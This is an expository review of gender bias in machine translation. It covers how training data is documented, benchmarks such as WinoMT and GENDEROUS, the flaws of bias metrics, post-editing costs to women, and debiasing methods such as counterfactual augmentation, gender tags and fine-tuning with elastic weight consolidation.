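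*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Developers often mentioned bias and fairness but rarely described them in depth. The sample is small and covers many kinds of model, so it can't show how well developers document current translation systems. But it suggests that detailed information about bias is still not routine, even after the rise of LLMs.

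Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with evidence on how people use them. They describe practitioners who have too little time and incentive to write documentation, and whose tools don't fit their daily work. They also warn that facts about how people labelled or reviewed data may be very difficult to recover later. The users of Europarl had this problem and had to leave out the questions on collection and cleaning.

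Automation would help with the workload. Liang and colleagues found that software had written about 85% of the sections on environmental impact, one of the few kinds that were becoming more common. Gebru and colleagues would object that nobody reflects on a text that a program fills in. For gender counts, a compromise seems possible. Software could easily print the ratio of "Arzt" to "Ärztin" for every new German corpus, but it would print a wrong number if it took every "Frau" to mean "woman", because the word can also mean "wife" or "Mrs." Software can do the counting, but someone who knows the language has to choose the words and interpret the result.

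### Does documentation change what developers do?

Only eight of the 37 documentation frameworks that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed came with any evidence of how they worked in practice.

The most relevant experiment is in Boyd's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. Boyd gave engineers a facial recognition problem and unfamiliar training data, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Those who also received a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than the others, and relied on it extensively to work out what an issue involved.

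This is good evidence that a datasheet can direct attention. But Boyd separates noticing a problem, understanding it and deciding what to do, and the clearest benefits were in the first two. The result may also depend on what the datasheet contains. An engineer who read only the Europarl answer on evidence of bias might become less worried about gender.

Liang and colleagues tested whether documenting a model affects how often it is downloaded. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, the new cards made no clear difference.

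The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is a weak explanation because they uploaded the batches only a week apart, both within three weeks of the holiday. With so few models, the difference could be due to chance. In any case, more downloads would show that people like documented models, which might encourage developers to write cards, but they would not show that anyone chose a less biased model or used one more carefully.

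Together, the two experiments suggest that documentation can help engineers see a problem they would otherwise miss. Neither experiment tested whether the engineers then build a system that translates women's job titles correctly.

### Text that nobody outside can inspect

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet doesn't prove that a dataset contains what its creators describe, and that it isn't a complete solution to bias. Creators can't foresee every use of their data. Finding a skew often requires knowing people's gender, and creators who scrape text from websites usually have no way to ask. A datasheet for such a corpus may have to list the writers' gender as unknown, although counting the words, as in the German audit, is still possible.

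That count requires access to the text. A company may have reasons to withhold the text or describe it only vaguely. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can reveal proprietary information and create legal risks. Winecoff and Bogen also point out that a company can document a system completely without making the documents available to the people who use it.

Documenting training data is more important with LLMs. Of the 28 papers from 2024 on gender in MT that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, 14 worked with LLMs. An audit of translated sentence pairs would miss the single-language text that makes up most of an LLM's training data. Even if the developer published every translated sentence in that data, the masculine forms in its ordinary German text would still affect which German word the model used for a doctor.

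A university buying a translation service for its staff biographies can ask the supplier what data the system learned from and how often each gender appears in it. Unless a contract or law requires the supplier to answer, the university may have only the translations to examine.

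## Measuring bias in translations and its cost to users

A buyer who can't see a translation system's training data can still test its output. The usual method is to translate a fixed set of sentences, find the words that refer to people and count the masculine and feminine forms. This measures how often the system gets gender wrong, or which gender it uses more often when the source doesn't specify one. It doesn't measure how much work people have to do to correct those choices, which researchers have measured far less often.

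### The WinoMT test

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer published WinoMT, one of the most widely used tests, in 2019. It has 3,888 English sentences, drawn from two earlier test sets for coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions two people and has a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful." Here "she" is the housekeeper, so an Italian translation should use a feminine form of "housekeeper." The chief's gender is unknown and doesn't affect the score.

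To score a translation, one program matches its words to those of the original to find the Italian for "housekeeper", and another identifies that word's grammatical gender. The tester then checks that gender against the English pronoun. Testing a new system or adding a language takes little work because nobody has to write a reference translation. If the software finds no gender, the standard procedure counts the translation as wrong.

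WinoMT also has two subsets of 1,584 sentences each, as Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* In the pro-stereotypical subset, the pronoun matches the gender more common in the job according to US labour statistics, so the housekeeper is "she". In the anti-stereotypical subset, the housekeeper is "he".

Testers usually report accuracy (the share of people given the right gender), the gap in F1 between masculine and feminine cases, and the gap in performance between the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical subsets.

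### What the gaps measure

F1 combines recall and precision. For feminine forms, recall is the share of the women in the test whom the system translated as women. Precision is the share of the system's feminine translations that were in fact about women. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has 1,000 masculine and 1,000 feminine cases, and every error takes the other gender. The numbers are invented.

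| | Translated as masculine | Translated as feminine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 900 | 100 |
| 1,000 women | 500 | 500 |

The system is right in 1,400 of 2,000 cases, so its accuracy is 70%. Of the 1,400 masculine forms it produced, 900 were right, so masculine precision is 0.643. With a recall of 0.9, masculine F1 is 0.75. Of the 600 feminine forms it produced, 500 were right, so feminine precision is 0.833. With a recall of 0.5, feminine F1 is 0.625. The gap between the two F1 scores is 0.125, or 12.5 points.

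The F1 gap looks modest for a system that misgenders half of the women and a tenth of the men. The system uses feminine forms sparingly and is usually right when it does, so its high precision for women partly makes up for its low recall. Readers also need the recall figures, 90% for men and 50% for women, to see who gets misgendered.

A bigger flaw of the stereotype gap is that it can be small either because stereotypes don't affect a system's translations or merely because the system hardly ever produces a feminine form. Half of the people in each subset are men, so a system that always uses the masculine scores 50% on both and has a stereotype gap of zero. Its masculine F1 would be 0.67 and its feminine F1 zero, a gap of 67 points.

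Something similar happens with real systems. The table gives English-to-Italian WinoMT results from the 2025 study and a follow-up in which Manna and colleagues added LLMs. The first three models are NMT systems and the last two are LLMs. The stereotype gap here is a difference in accuracy.

| Model | Men right | Women right | Stereotype gap (points) | Minimal Pair Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
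| OPUS-MT | 70.1% | 20.6% | 21.5 | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6% | 41.8% | 27.6 | 30.2% |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 22.6 | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 24.7 | 13.1% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 26.2 | 36.7% |

A buyer who chose among the five systems by stereotype gap alone would pick OPUS-MT, which has the smallest gap but uses the correct gender for the fewest women. TowerInstruct uses the correct gender for the most women, although it has the second-largest gap.

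### Whether a system uses the pronoun

A system can also get a sentence right by luck. If it always translates "librarian" as feminine, it will get a sentence with "she" right without using the pronoun. The last column of the table, Minimal Pair Accuracy, corrects for this. Manna and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" and counted a pair as correct only if the system got both sentences right. A system that always uses the masculine or always follows the stereotype scores zero.

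The best of the five models translated fewer than four in ten pairs correctly. Jobs that people associate with women made up 82% of OPUS-MT's correct pairs and 73% of Llama 2's. A "he" in the sentence often led the models to translate "housekeeper" as masculine, but a "she" rarely led them to translate "mechanic" as feminine. Llama 2 never produced "la meccanica". TowerInstruct was the exception, with its correct pairs split almost evenly between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men.

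Manna and colleagues added a measure called Prior Bias, the gender balance of a model's output when the English has only "they". Used with Minimal Pair Accuracy, it helps distinguish a system that misses the cue from one whose masculine default is so strong that the cue can't change the result.

The researchers compared three stages of the same model: Llama 2, TowerBase (Llama 2 after further training on text that included translations), and TowerInstruct (TowerBase after tuning on translation instructions). The attention weights linking the job title to a feminine pronoun were higher in TowerBase than in Llama 2, but the output was no better. Prior Bias stayed at about 85% masculine and Minimal Pair Accuracy at about 12%. Only TowerInstruct's translations improved. Its accuracy for women was 29 points higher than Llama 2's, but this gain was partly offset by an 8-point drop in accuracy for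 men, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

These models are small by current standards (the LLMs have seven billion parameters), and the tests cover one language pair. The results are therefore better evidence about the measures than about the translation systems people use today.

### How reliable the labels are

All these figures depend on software that classifies Italian words as masculine or feminine. *Rethinking Gender Annotation for Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove, 2026) checked it against a linguist's labels for 1,000 Italian translations of WinoMT sentences, half by Llama 2 and half by TowerInstruct. WinoMT's software matched the linguist's labels on 92% of the Llama 2 translations and 88% of the TowerInstruct translations. An LLM, Qwen3-8B, matched them on 92% of both sets when the prompt included a few examples.

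WinoMT's software often misses a word's gender because it has matched the wrong words or can't analyse the right one, while the LLM tends to assign a gender where there is none. "L'assistente" (the assistant) can be a man or a woman, but in one case the LLM treated "l'" as short for the feminine "la" and so labelled the assistant a woman. With a different prompt, it labelled the same phrase correctly in one sentence and wrongly in another.

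In 11% to 12% of the translations, the linguist found no gender to label, often because the Italian form can refer to anyone. WinoMT counts all of these as errors, even those that misgender nobody. A system that used a form like "l'assistente" for every job would score 0% for accuracy. Label errors also make it hard to rank systems with similar scores. TowerInstruct's overall accuracy on WinoMT is 58.6% and NLLB-200's is 57.0%, a difference that mislabelling could easily produce.

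The study relied on a single linguist, which is defensible for Italian because the grammar usually makes the gender clear. Gender is harder to label in Dutch, where most job titles apply to people of any gender. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, labelled translations into four languages by hand and also had GPT-4o label them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.85 for DeepL's Greek translations but averaged 0.14 for Dutch, because the researchers followed the main Dutch dictionary and labelled these job titles neutral, while GPT-4o labelled most of them masculine. The same Dutch output would therefore look mostly neutral under the researchers' labels and mostly masculine under GPT-4o's.

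### Tests on natural text

WinoMT's sentences come from templates, and few people write like that. Two other test sets use real sentences, MuST-SHE from TED talks and MT-GenEval from Wikipedia biographies. For each English sentence, both sets provide two translations that differ only in gender, so a tester can check which one a system's output is closer to.

Natural text includes gendered words other than job titles. In the MuST-SHE sentence "I immediately began to doubt myself", the Italian for "myself" is "me stesso" if the speaker is a man and "me stessa" if she is a woman. WinoMT has no sentences like this. However, test sets like MuST-SHE cover fewer languages, because someone has to write and check the paired translations for each one.

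The *ConGA* guidelines take a third approach, which requires no machine translations but takes a linguist a lot of time. The linguist tagged each mention of a person in a set of English sentences from TED talks as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and numbered the people so that mentions of the same person could be linked. In the Italian translations, the linguist tagged only words whose form shows a gender.

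Of the 1,559 English tags, 909 were ambiguous, many of them for words like "I" and "you". TowerInstruct gave a gender to 250 of the ambiguous mentions, and 215 of those were masculine. mBART also gave a gender to 250, and 221 were masculine. When the English made clear that someone was a woman and the Italian showed a gender, TowerInstruct was right 104 times and wrong 8 times, while mBART was right 88 times and wrong 25.

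That is far better than the same two models did on WinoMT, where they gave only about half of the women the correct gender. The comparison is rough, since nearly 490 English tags had no gendered Italian word to match. The models probably did worse on WinoMT because it is deliberately hard. Its pronoun often comes after the job title and may contradict the stereotype, while a speaker at a TED talk may begin a sentence with "Women". WinoMT is therefore useful for exposing a weakness but doesn't predict well how often users will run into it. On ordinary text, these two models seem to make fewer errors by contradicting the source than by using masculine forms where the source doesn't specify gender.

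F1 scores from different tests aren't comparable either. TowerInstruct translated women as men eight times and never did the reverse, yet its F1 score under the ConGA formulas is slightly higher for feminine forms (41%) than for masculine ones (38%). The masculine score is low because every masculine form used for a person of unknown gender lowers its precision. Recall is low for both genders because Italian often leaves out pronouns that English has to include.

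Counting gendered words can also miss bias. Mamo and Nigatu built *Yeswa-Stories* (2026), a set of texts about women in three languages, and had people judge machine translations between Afaan Oromo and Amharic. One source sentence credits the fossil collector Mary Anning's investigations with a crucial role in several finds. NLLB's translation dropped the credit and left a neutral sentence. The annotators marked it as biased, but a program that looks for masculine endings would not have flagged it.

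### Tests from other languages, and how recent LLMs do

Most tests start from English, and WinoMT can't simply be translated into a language that has no "he" or "she". When Murillo and colleagues adapted it to Basque, many pairs of sentences became identical without the pronoun, and 1,827 sentences remained. The Basque version therefore tests what a system does without a gender cue, rather than whether it follows one. The researchers also had to change details such as currencies and emergency numbers, and find Basque equivalents for 78 occupations.

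Newer or larger models did not reliably match the gender makeup of the Basque workforce more closely. For translations into Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.26) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.19) scored below the older NLLB (0.44). For housekeepers, nearly all of whom are women, the systems' masculine score in Spanish corresponds to masculine forms in about 85% of translations.

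The researchers also tested the opposite direction, using 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, each in a masculine and a feminine version, to see whether systems generally translated sentences about women worse. Most didn't. Batua, a commercial service, did slightly better on masculine Spanish sentences, and NLLB did slightly better on feminine English ones. The sets are small and the scores were automatic, so the tests could have missed a small difference in quality.

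WinoTR, by Albayrak, is a test set for Turkish. A Chinese set allows a finer comparison of gender cues. Chinese nouns have no gender, and "he" and "she" sound the same but have different characters. Xu, Mendes and Hsu (2026), in *A Chinese Challenge Set to Assess Gender Bias in Automated Translation*, put each of 45 occupations into 11 sentence patterns, for 495 sentences. Some patterns had no gender cue. Others had the word for "male" or "female" right before the job title, or a written pronoun elsewhere in the sentence. In February and March 2026, the researchers translated the sentences into Portuguese with eight systems, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepL and Google Translate.

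All eight systems translated the gender correctly every time when "male" or "female" came before the job title, so they can produce the feminine forms. With no cue, they mostly used the masculine. In complex sentences where the only cue was a pronoun, they matched masculine pronouns much more reliably than feminine ones, though the difference was smaller for the LLMs than for the two NMT services.

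LLMs are not less masculine when the source is silent. The GENDEROUS set has 510 English sentences such as "The assistant finished the work", most of them with an added adjective. In early 2025, Hackenbuchner and colleagues had four systems translate them into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch. This is the average share of masculine translations in Greek, German and Spanish, leaving out the sentences with "their":

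| System | Masculine share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.7% |
| Google Translate | 71.3% |
| DeepL | 70.3% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 65.7% |

EuroLLM's figure is lower partly because some of its translations were so faulty that the researchers labelled them as errors. Almost all the feminine forms were for jobs in which most US workers are women. For the other jobs, the share of masculine forms was about 90% whatever the adjective.

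The set also includes 30 sentences with "their", such as "The assistant finished their work", for which the researchers accepted only gender-neutral translations. In Greek, German and Spanish, no system produced a neutral translation more than 7% of the time. The two NMT services sometimes treated "their" as plural and translated one firefighter as a crew. GPT-4o did better in Dutch, where 70% of its translations were neutral.

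These results suggest that recent LLMs reliably translate gender when the cue is next to the job title, are less reliable when it depends on a distant pronoun, and still mostly use masculine forms when there is no cue. The newest results date from early 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Better use of context should help with pronouns, but it can't determine a person's gender when the source text leaves it ambiguous.

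### Quality scores that prefer the masculine

Developers rely on automatic quality scores to compare systems and decide what to improve. Many of these scores come from quality estimation, in which a model rates a translation against the source text, without a human translation for comparison. If the model rates masculine forms higher, developers who aim for a higher score may make their systems use more masculine forms without noticing.

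Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) tested for this on a large scale in *GAMBIT+*. They took the ambiguous English texts about 436 groups of occupations that they had used to compare translation systems, and added Turkish and Finnish versions. An LLM then produced a masculine and a feminine translation of each text into 11 languages. The two translations were meant to differ only in gender, so a fair metric should score them about the same.

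All ten metrics showed statistically significant differences, although with thousands of texts per language even a trivial difference would be significant. The size of the differences is harder to judge. The researchers expressed each metric's average difference as a percentage of the range of its scores, and the results ran from 3% to 104%. An average difference can't exceed the full range of individual scores, so the range must have been calculated from figures that were already averages. The percentages are therefore more useful for ranking the metrics than for measuring how biased each one is.

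The metrics favoured masculine translations most strongly for jobs such as ships' engineers and plumbers, and tended to rate the feminine version higher for midwives, childcare workers and fashion models. Even the occupation with the tenth-strongest masculine preference had an average difference of 15.4%, more than twice the 7.2% for the occupation with the strongest feminine preference. The differences also grew with the number of gendered words in a text, so a long biography with many adjectives and participles could lose more in score than a short sentence.

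Some of this may come from the test itself. In the paper's Icelandic example, the professor becomes "Herra prófessorinn" in one version and "Frú prófessorinn" in the other, which adds a "Mr" or "Mrs" that wasn't in the original text. A metric could reasonably give both versions lower scores for that, and it might penalise the two titles differently because one is less usual. Someone who accepts the masculine as the conventional form for unknown people could also say that the metrics are right to prefer it, but that wouldn't explain why they don't prefer it for midwives.

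Filandrianos and colleagues conclude that developers should audit and recalibrate these metrics. Zaranis and colleagues had already found gender bias in quality estimation with smaller datasets, and *FairQE* (2026) proposes a method for reducing it. Until such methods are in common use, a reported rise in a supplier's overall quality score doesn't show whether its translations handle gender better, and may even hide that they handle it worse.

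### What the errors cost users

None of these tests involves anyone who needs a translation. For *What the Harm?* (2024), Savoldi, Papi and colleagues searched the main archive of language-technology papers and found 105 on gender in machine translation. Only 24 had involved people in measuring bias, and in 18 of those, people judged the output. The researchers therefore set out to measure the extra work that a biased translation causes by having people correct machine translations, a task called post-editing.

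The 88 participants were mostly professional translators, but included a group of 14 Italian high-school students. They corrected Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. They were told to make only essential changes and to ensure that the people in the text were women in some sentences and men in others. Each set had 250 sentences, and two different people corrected each sentence, one into each gender. Each person did about 15 sentences in each gender, and the order varied so that tiredness or practice would affect both equally. The participants didn't know what the study was about.

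The table gives the total editing time in hours and minutes for each set, and how many of its 250 sentences someone changed.

| Editors, language and text | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Changed, feminine | Changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Italian, gender stated | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Professionals, Italian, TED talks in the first person | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
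| Professionals, Italian, ambiguous biographies | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Professionals, Spanish, ambiguous biographies | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| Professionals, German, ambiguous biographies | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Students, Italian, ambiguous biographies | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 221 | 64 |

The feminine versions took a little over twice as long. The extra 79 minutes come to about 19 seconds per sentence, so a woman with a ten-sentence biography would lose about three minutes. The edit rate, roughly the number of changes per 100 words of corrected text, averaged 12.74 for feminine versions and 3.98 for masculine ones. The feminine rate is 3.2 times as high, although the researchers put it at four times in the paper's summary.

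The gap was smallest where the English stated the gender, but even with "she" in the source, the feminine versions took 36% longer. Where the source was ambiguous, Google Translate had nearly always chosen the masculine, so editors had to change almost every sentence to make it feminine.

The students took more than four times as long on the feminine versions as on the masculine ones, the largest difference in percentage terms. In minutes, their gap was almost the same as the professionals' on the same sentences (1 hour 38 minutes against 1 hour 41). The students corrected little besides gender, while the professionals also improved other things in both versions. The similar gaps are a good sign that the difference of about 100 minutes comes from gender.

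The researchers then estimated what a customer would pay a translator for this work. They assumed a full price of €0.09 per English word and an average text set of 5,629 words. Under one common scheme, the translator gets 35% of the full price if the edit rate is below 10 and 40% if it is between 10 and 20. The professionals' average edit rate for Italian was 4.60 for masculine versions and 10.92 for feminine ones, so the masculine text would cost €177.30 and the feminine one €202.63. Under another scheme, the price depends only on the length of the text, so both would cost €177.30 and the translator would not be paid for the extra work on the feminine text.

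The 14% price difference is an illustration, not a finding about the market. It depends on the feminine edit rate being just above the threshold of 10. At a rate of 9.9, the two prices would have been equal, even though the feminine version would still have needed more than twice as many changes. The measured times are much stronger evidence than the price difference.

The study also compared this effort with automatic scores. For each sentence, the researchers took the difference between the feminine and masculine versions in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and compared it with the differences in edit rate and editing time. The correlations were −0.19 and −0.18. They should be negative, because a good translation has a high BLEU score and needs few edits, but values this close to zero mean that BLEU is a poor predictor of how much work a sentence will need. Edit rate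 and editing time correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.54. COMET, a newer metric that usually matches human judgement better than BLEU, did even worse in this comparison.

Savoldi and colleagues conclude that automatic measures of bias may not reflect the harm to users. Their data support this for single sentences, but BLEU is known to be unreliable on single sentences. A buyer wants to know whether a system with a smaller gap in its scores would save women time. A study of one system can't answer that, so researchers would need to run the same experiment with several systems, some more biased than others.

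The editing times have other limits. All the sentences needed a gendered translation, as biographies and CVs often do, so the average gap would be smaller in a text that rarely mentions people. The editors were skilled, and the researchers expect people who know the target language less well to take longer or miss errors. The study left out neutral and non-binary forms because editors who had never used them would have been slower for that reason alone. It also compared feminine texts with masculine ones, not women with men as users, so a man who edits a female colleague's biography does the same extra work.

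Google Translate's output has changed since the experiment, and an LLM may need fewer corrections where the source states the gender. There is less reason to expect improvement on ambiguous text, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 still often choose the masculine. Users can avoid most of the editing by stating the right gender in the LLM prompt, but only those who already expect the error will think to do this.

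## Changing the training data and the model

A team that has measured gender bias in its translation system can try to reduce it by changing the training text or the trained network. Researchers call both approaches debiasing. Of the 133 papers that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 51 proposed a way to reduce the bias, and no method was clearly best. The methods are hard to compare because most researchers test their own on a narrow benchmark or a few languages.

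The European Commission's expert group on AI recommended in its 2019 ethics guidelines that developers deal with biases in a dataset before training on it. A 2021 experiment tested this advice on translation, with discouraging results.

### Removing, copying and swapping sentences

The researchers who had counted "Arzt" and "Ärztin" in the English–German corpus of 17.2 million sentence pairs also trained an ordinary NMT system on the whole corpus. They then trained three more from scratch on altered versions of it, using the same network design. To find sentences about men or women, they searched the English side for 104 pairs of words such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter".

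For the first version, they removed every sentence pair whose English side had unequal numbers of masculine and feminine words. Sentences with neither counted as balanced, so 15.5 million pairs remained. For the second, they kept every pair and added copies of those with more feminine than masculine words until the totals were equal.

The third version used counterfactual augmentation, which adds gender-swapped copies of sentences. A program turned "He is a doctor" into "She is a doctor" by exchanging the listed words. The ordinary system then translated the new English sentences into German, because paying people to translate well over a million sentences would have been too expensive.

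The researchers tested gender with WinoMT and general quality with BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human translation:

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human translation, *p*₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four. *B* lowers the score if the output is too short and is otherwise 1. A score of 100 would mean a word-for-word match, which even human translators rarely achieve. Scores are comparable only on the same test set. A few wrong gender endings hardly affect BLEU, so a team has to measure gender separately.

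| Training data | BLEU | Gender accuracy | Masculine outputs per feminine one | Stereotype gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 42.7 | 60.1% | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Sentences removed | 38.2 | 47.9% | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Sentences copied | 40.4 | 62.0% | 3.0 | 17.5 |
| Swapped sentences added | 41.1 | 59.1% | 3.4 | 9.0 |

Removing a tenth of the training data lowered the BLEU score by 4.5 points and made the bias much worse. The filter discarded sentences containing only "she" as well as those containing only "he". Feminine German forms were already scarce, and the filter left even fewer of them to train on. The system's stereotype gap is small only because it translates nearly everyone as male.

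Copying sentences raised accuracy by 3.2% in relative terms, but it lowered BLEU by 5.4% and widened the stereotype gap. The researchers attribute this to the system learning the repeated sentences too closely, including the roles that women had in them. For example, if the women in a corpus are mostly nurses, copying those sentences gives the system more examples of women as nurses.

Adding swapped sentences lowered BLEU by 1.6 points, the smallest drop of the three, but gender accuracy also fell by a point. The weakness is in the translation step. If the ordinary system translated "The doctor finished her work" with the masculine "Arzt", the new sentence pair trained the next system to do the same. The method therefore needs a less biased translator to start with.

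Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, had already isolated this effect. They continued training an existing system on sentences with gendered words from the training data, once with the original translations and once with machine translations of the same English, without swapping anything in either set. The F1 gap between men and women was larger with machine translations than with the originals in all three languages they tested: 20.0 points against 15.9 in German, 31.6 against 24.3 in Spanish, and 23.0 against 12.2 in Hebrew.

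A program could instead swap a person's gender directly in the German text, but it would have to change every article, adjective and pronoun that refers to that person and none that refer to anyone else. The best-known method for languages with grammatical gender, published in 2019, changes one noun at a time.

### Why balancing the English leaves the German masculine

All three methods balanced the English side on the assumption that this would balance the German too. The researchers give the example of "engineers say", which becomes "Ingenieure sagen". The English has no gendered word, so the filter keeps the sentence and the copying and swapping programs skip it. But "Ingenieure" is a masculine plural, which by convention covers engineers of any gender. The system therefore still learns to connect "engineer" with a masculine form, however many times "she" appears elsewhere.

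Such sentences make up most of the data. In each of the three corpora that Saunders and Byrne used, only 11% to 12% of the sentence pairs had a listed word on the English side. Balancing those pairs does not change the German in the rest.

Their Spanish system is a useful check because its training text, taken from United Nations documents, was nearly balanced from the start, with 1.1 masculine words for each feminine one on the English side. Yet on WinoMT the system produced more than six masculine forms for each feminine one. Much of the balance came from phrases such as "empower women" and "violence against women", which don't train a system to translate "the engineer" with a feminine form.

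A team could balance the German instead, by rewriting "Ingenieure" as "Ingenieurinnen und Ingenieure" (female and male engineers) throughout. That would change the original writers' wording in a large part of the corpus and commit the system to one side of the dispute over German usage.

### Gender tags

Another option is to keep the training sentences as they are and label each one with the speaker's gender, so that the system learns which forms go with which label. The user then supplies the label at translation time. Vanmassenhove and colleagues did this in 2018 with the European Parliament debates. The label is useful for a sentence like "I am a student", because the English doesn't specify the speaker's gender and Italian may need it.

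As Saunders and Byrne point out, tags give users control over the output but don't remove the bias. The system can still default to the masculine when nobody supplies a tag. The method also works only if somebody knows the right gender and one label is enough for the whole sentence. In "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", a feminine tag can't show which of the two is the woman. Tags on individual words solve that problem but require more labelling, in the training data and at translation time.

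Tags could work well for a university translating its staff biographies, since the staff can say which forms they want. A tag for non-binary people would need training examples that use the chosen forms, and ordinary text has very few.

### Debiased word embeddings

Before a network processes a word, it converts the word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that differences such as the one between "he" and "she" point in roughly the same direction, and that "nurse" and "programmer" lie towards opposite ends of it. If **g** is this direction, with length 1, and **w** is the embedding of a word that should be neutral, their correction is:

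**w**′ = **w** − (**w** · **g**)**g**

The term in brackets is how far the word leans towards one gender. Subtracting that part puts "nurse" at the midpoint between "he" and "she". In 2019, Joel Escudé Font and Marta Costa-jussà trained English–Spanish systems with debiased embeddings and reported better translations of job titles. Their test sentences had one job title and one pronoun each, so the system didn't have to work out who the pronoun referred to.

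In the same year, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg called such methods "lipstick on a pig" in the title of a paper. They found that the correction reduces bias according to the methods' own measure but leaves much of it in place. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and other jobs that people associate with women. A network can learn the old association from those words.

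The critique concerned embeddings alone, but later results in translation are consistent with it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* applied the correction to job titles in OPUS-MT, using the variant that had worked best in earlier tests. Gender accuracy rose by 0.18 points in Spanish, 0.52 in French and 0.78 in Ukrainian, and fell by 0.15 in Russian. General quality stayed almost the same. The method covered only job titles that the system stores as a single token, which excludes many rare ones. It also corrected only the English side, so it didn't address the decoder's tendency to choose frequent masculine forms. The paper also found that debiasing affected ambiguous sentences differently from those with a clear gender cue, so a team has to test the two separately.

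### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne used a method that takes less work. They trained the system on all the biased text, then trained it a little further on a tiny balanced set, a step called fine-tuning. To build the set, they put each of 194 job titles into the sentence "The [profession] finished his work" and again with "her", which made 388 English sentences. They translated these with an MT system, corrected the results by hand, and fine-tuned on them for a few minutes using a single graphics processor.

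The approach assumes that the system already has most of the words and grammar it needs, and that brief additional training will make it use them. In German, accuracy on WinoMT rose by 18.2 points, far more than any change to the full corpus had achieved, but BLEU fell by 1.9. The 2021 experiment used this result as its alternative to balancing the data.

The fall in BLEU is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. A system trained only on short sentences about people finishing their work gets worse at translating the news. When Saunders and Byrne continued training until the system had fully learned the small set, German accuracy reached 85.3%, but BLEU fell by 6.2 points.

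To limit the forgetting, they used elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Training normally adjusts a network's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to make an error measure *L* as small as possible. EWC adds a penalty for moving away from the original system:

*L*′(θ) = *L*(θ) + λ Σⱼ *F*ⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

Here θⱼ is the current value of parameter *j*, and θⱼᴮ is its value in the original, biased system. *F*ⱼ, an estimate of the Fisher information, is large if the original system's performance on its old data depends heavily on that parameter. If two parameters both move by 0.1, and *F* is 50 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the penalties are 0.5λ and 0.005λ, so training will mostly change the second. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. At zero, the method is ordinary fine-tuning, and at a very high value the network barely changes.

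With EWC, German accuracy was 74.2%, a relative gain of 23.5% over the original system, and BLEU fell by only 0.5 points. But accuracy was about four points lower than without EWC. One likely reason is that *F* comes from the old, biased data, so some of the parameters it protects may be the ones that produce the masculine default.

Saunders and Byrne also combined the two systems. The original system translates the sentence, a program lists every version of that translation with different gender endings, and the fine-tuned system chooses among them. The fine-tuned system can change only the gender, so it can do little other damage to the translation.

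| Method | German: BLEU, accuracy | Spanish: BLEU, accuracy | Hebrew: BLEU, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 42.7, 60.1% | 27.8, 49.6% | 23.8, 51.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 40.8, 78.3% | 26.7, 68.6% | 22.9, 65.7% |
| Fine-tuned until fully learned | 36.5, 85.3% | 25.3, 72.4% | 22.5, 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned with EWC | 42.2, 74.2% | 27.2, 67.8% | 23.3, 65.2% |
| Two systems combined | 42.5, 81.7% | 27.7, 68.4% | 23.6, 63.8% |

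The combined method also works on other companies' systems, because it needs only their output. On commercial translations from 2019 or earlier, it raised German accuracy from 59.4% to 80.0% for Google and from 48.6% to 78.4% for SYSTRAN.

### What the gain of 18 points shows

Of the 194 job titles in the fine-tuning set, 86 also occur in WinoMT, so the system may have learned the feminine forms of the test words without getting better at translating gender in general. To check, the researchers replaced every sentence containing one of those 86 titles with a sentence such as "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy then rose by 11.1 points, so the other 7.1 points of the original gain depended on having seen the test vocabulary.

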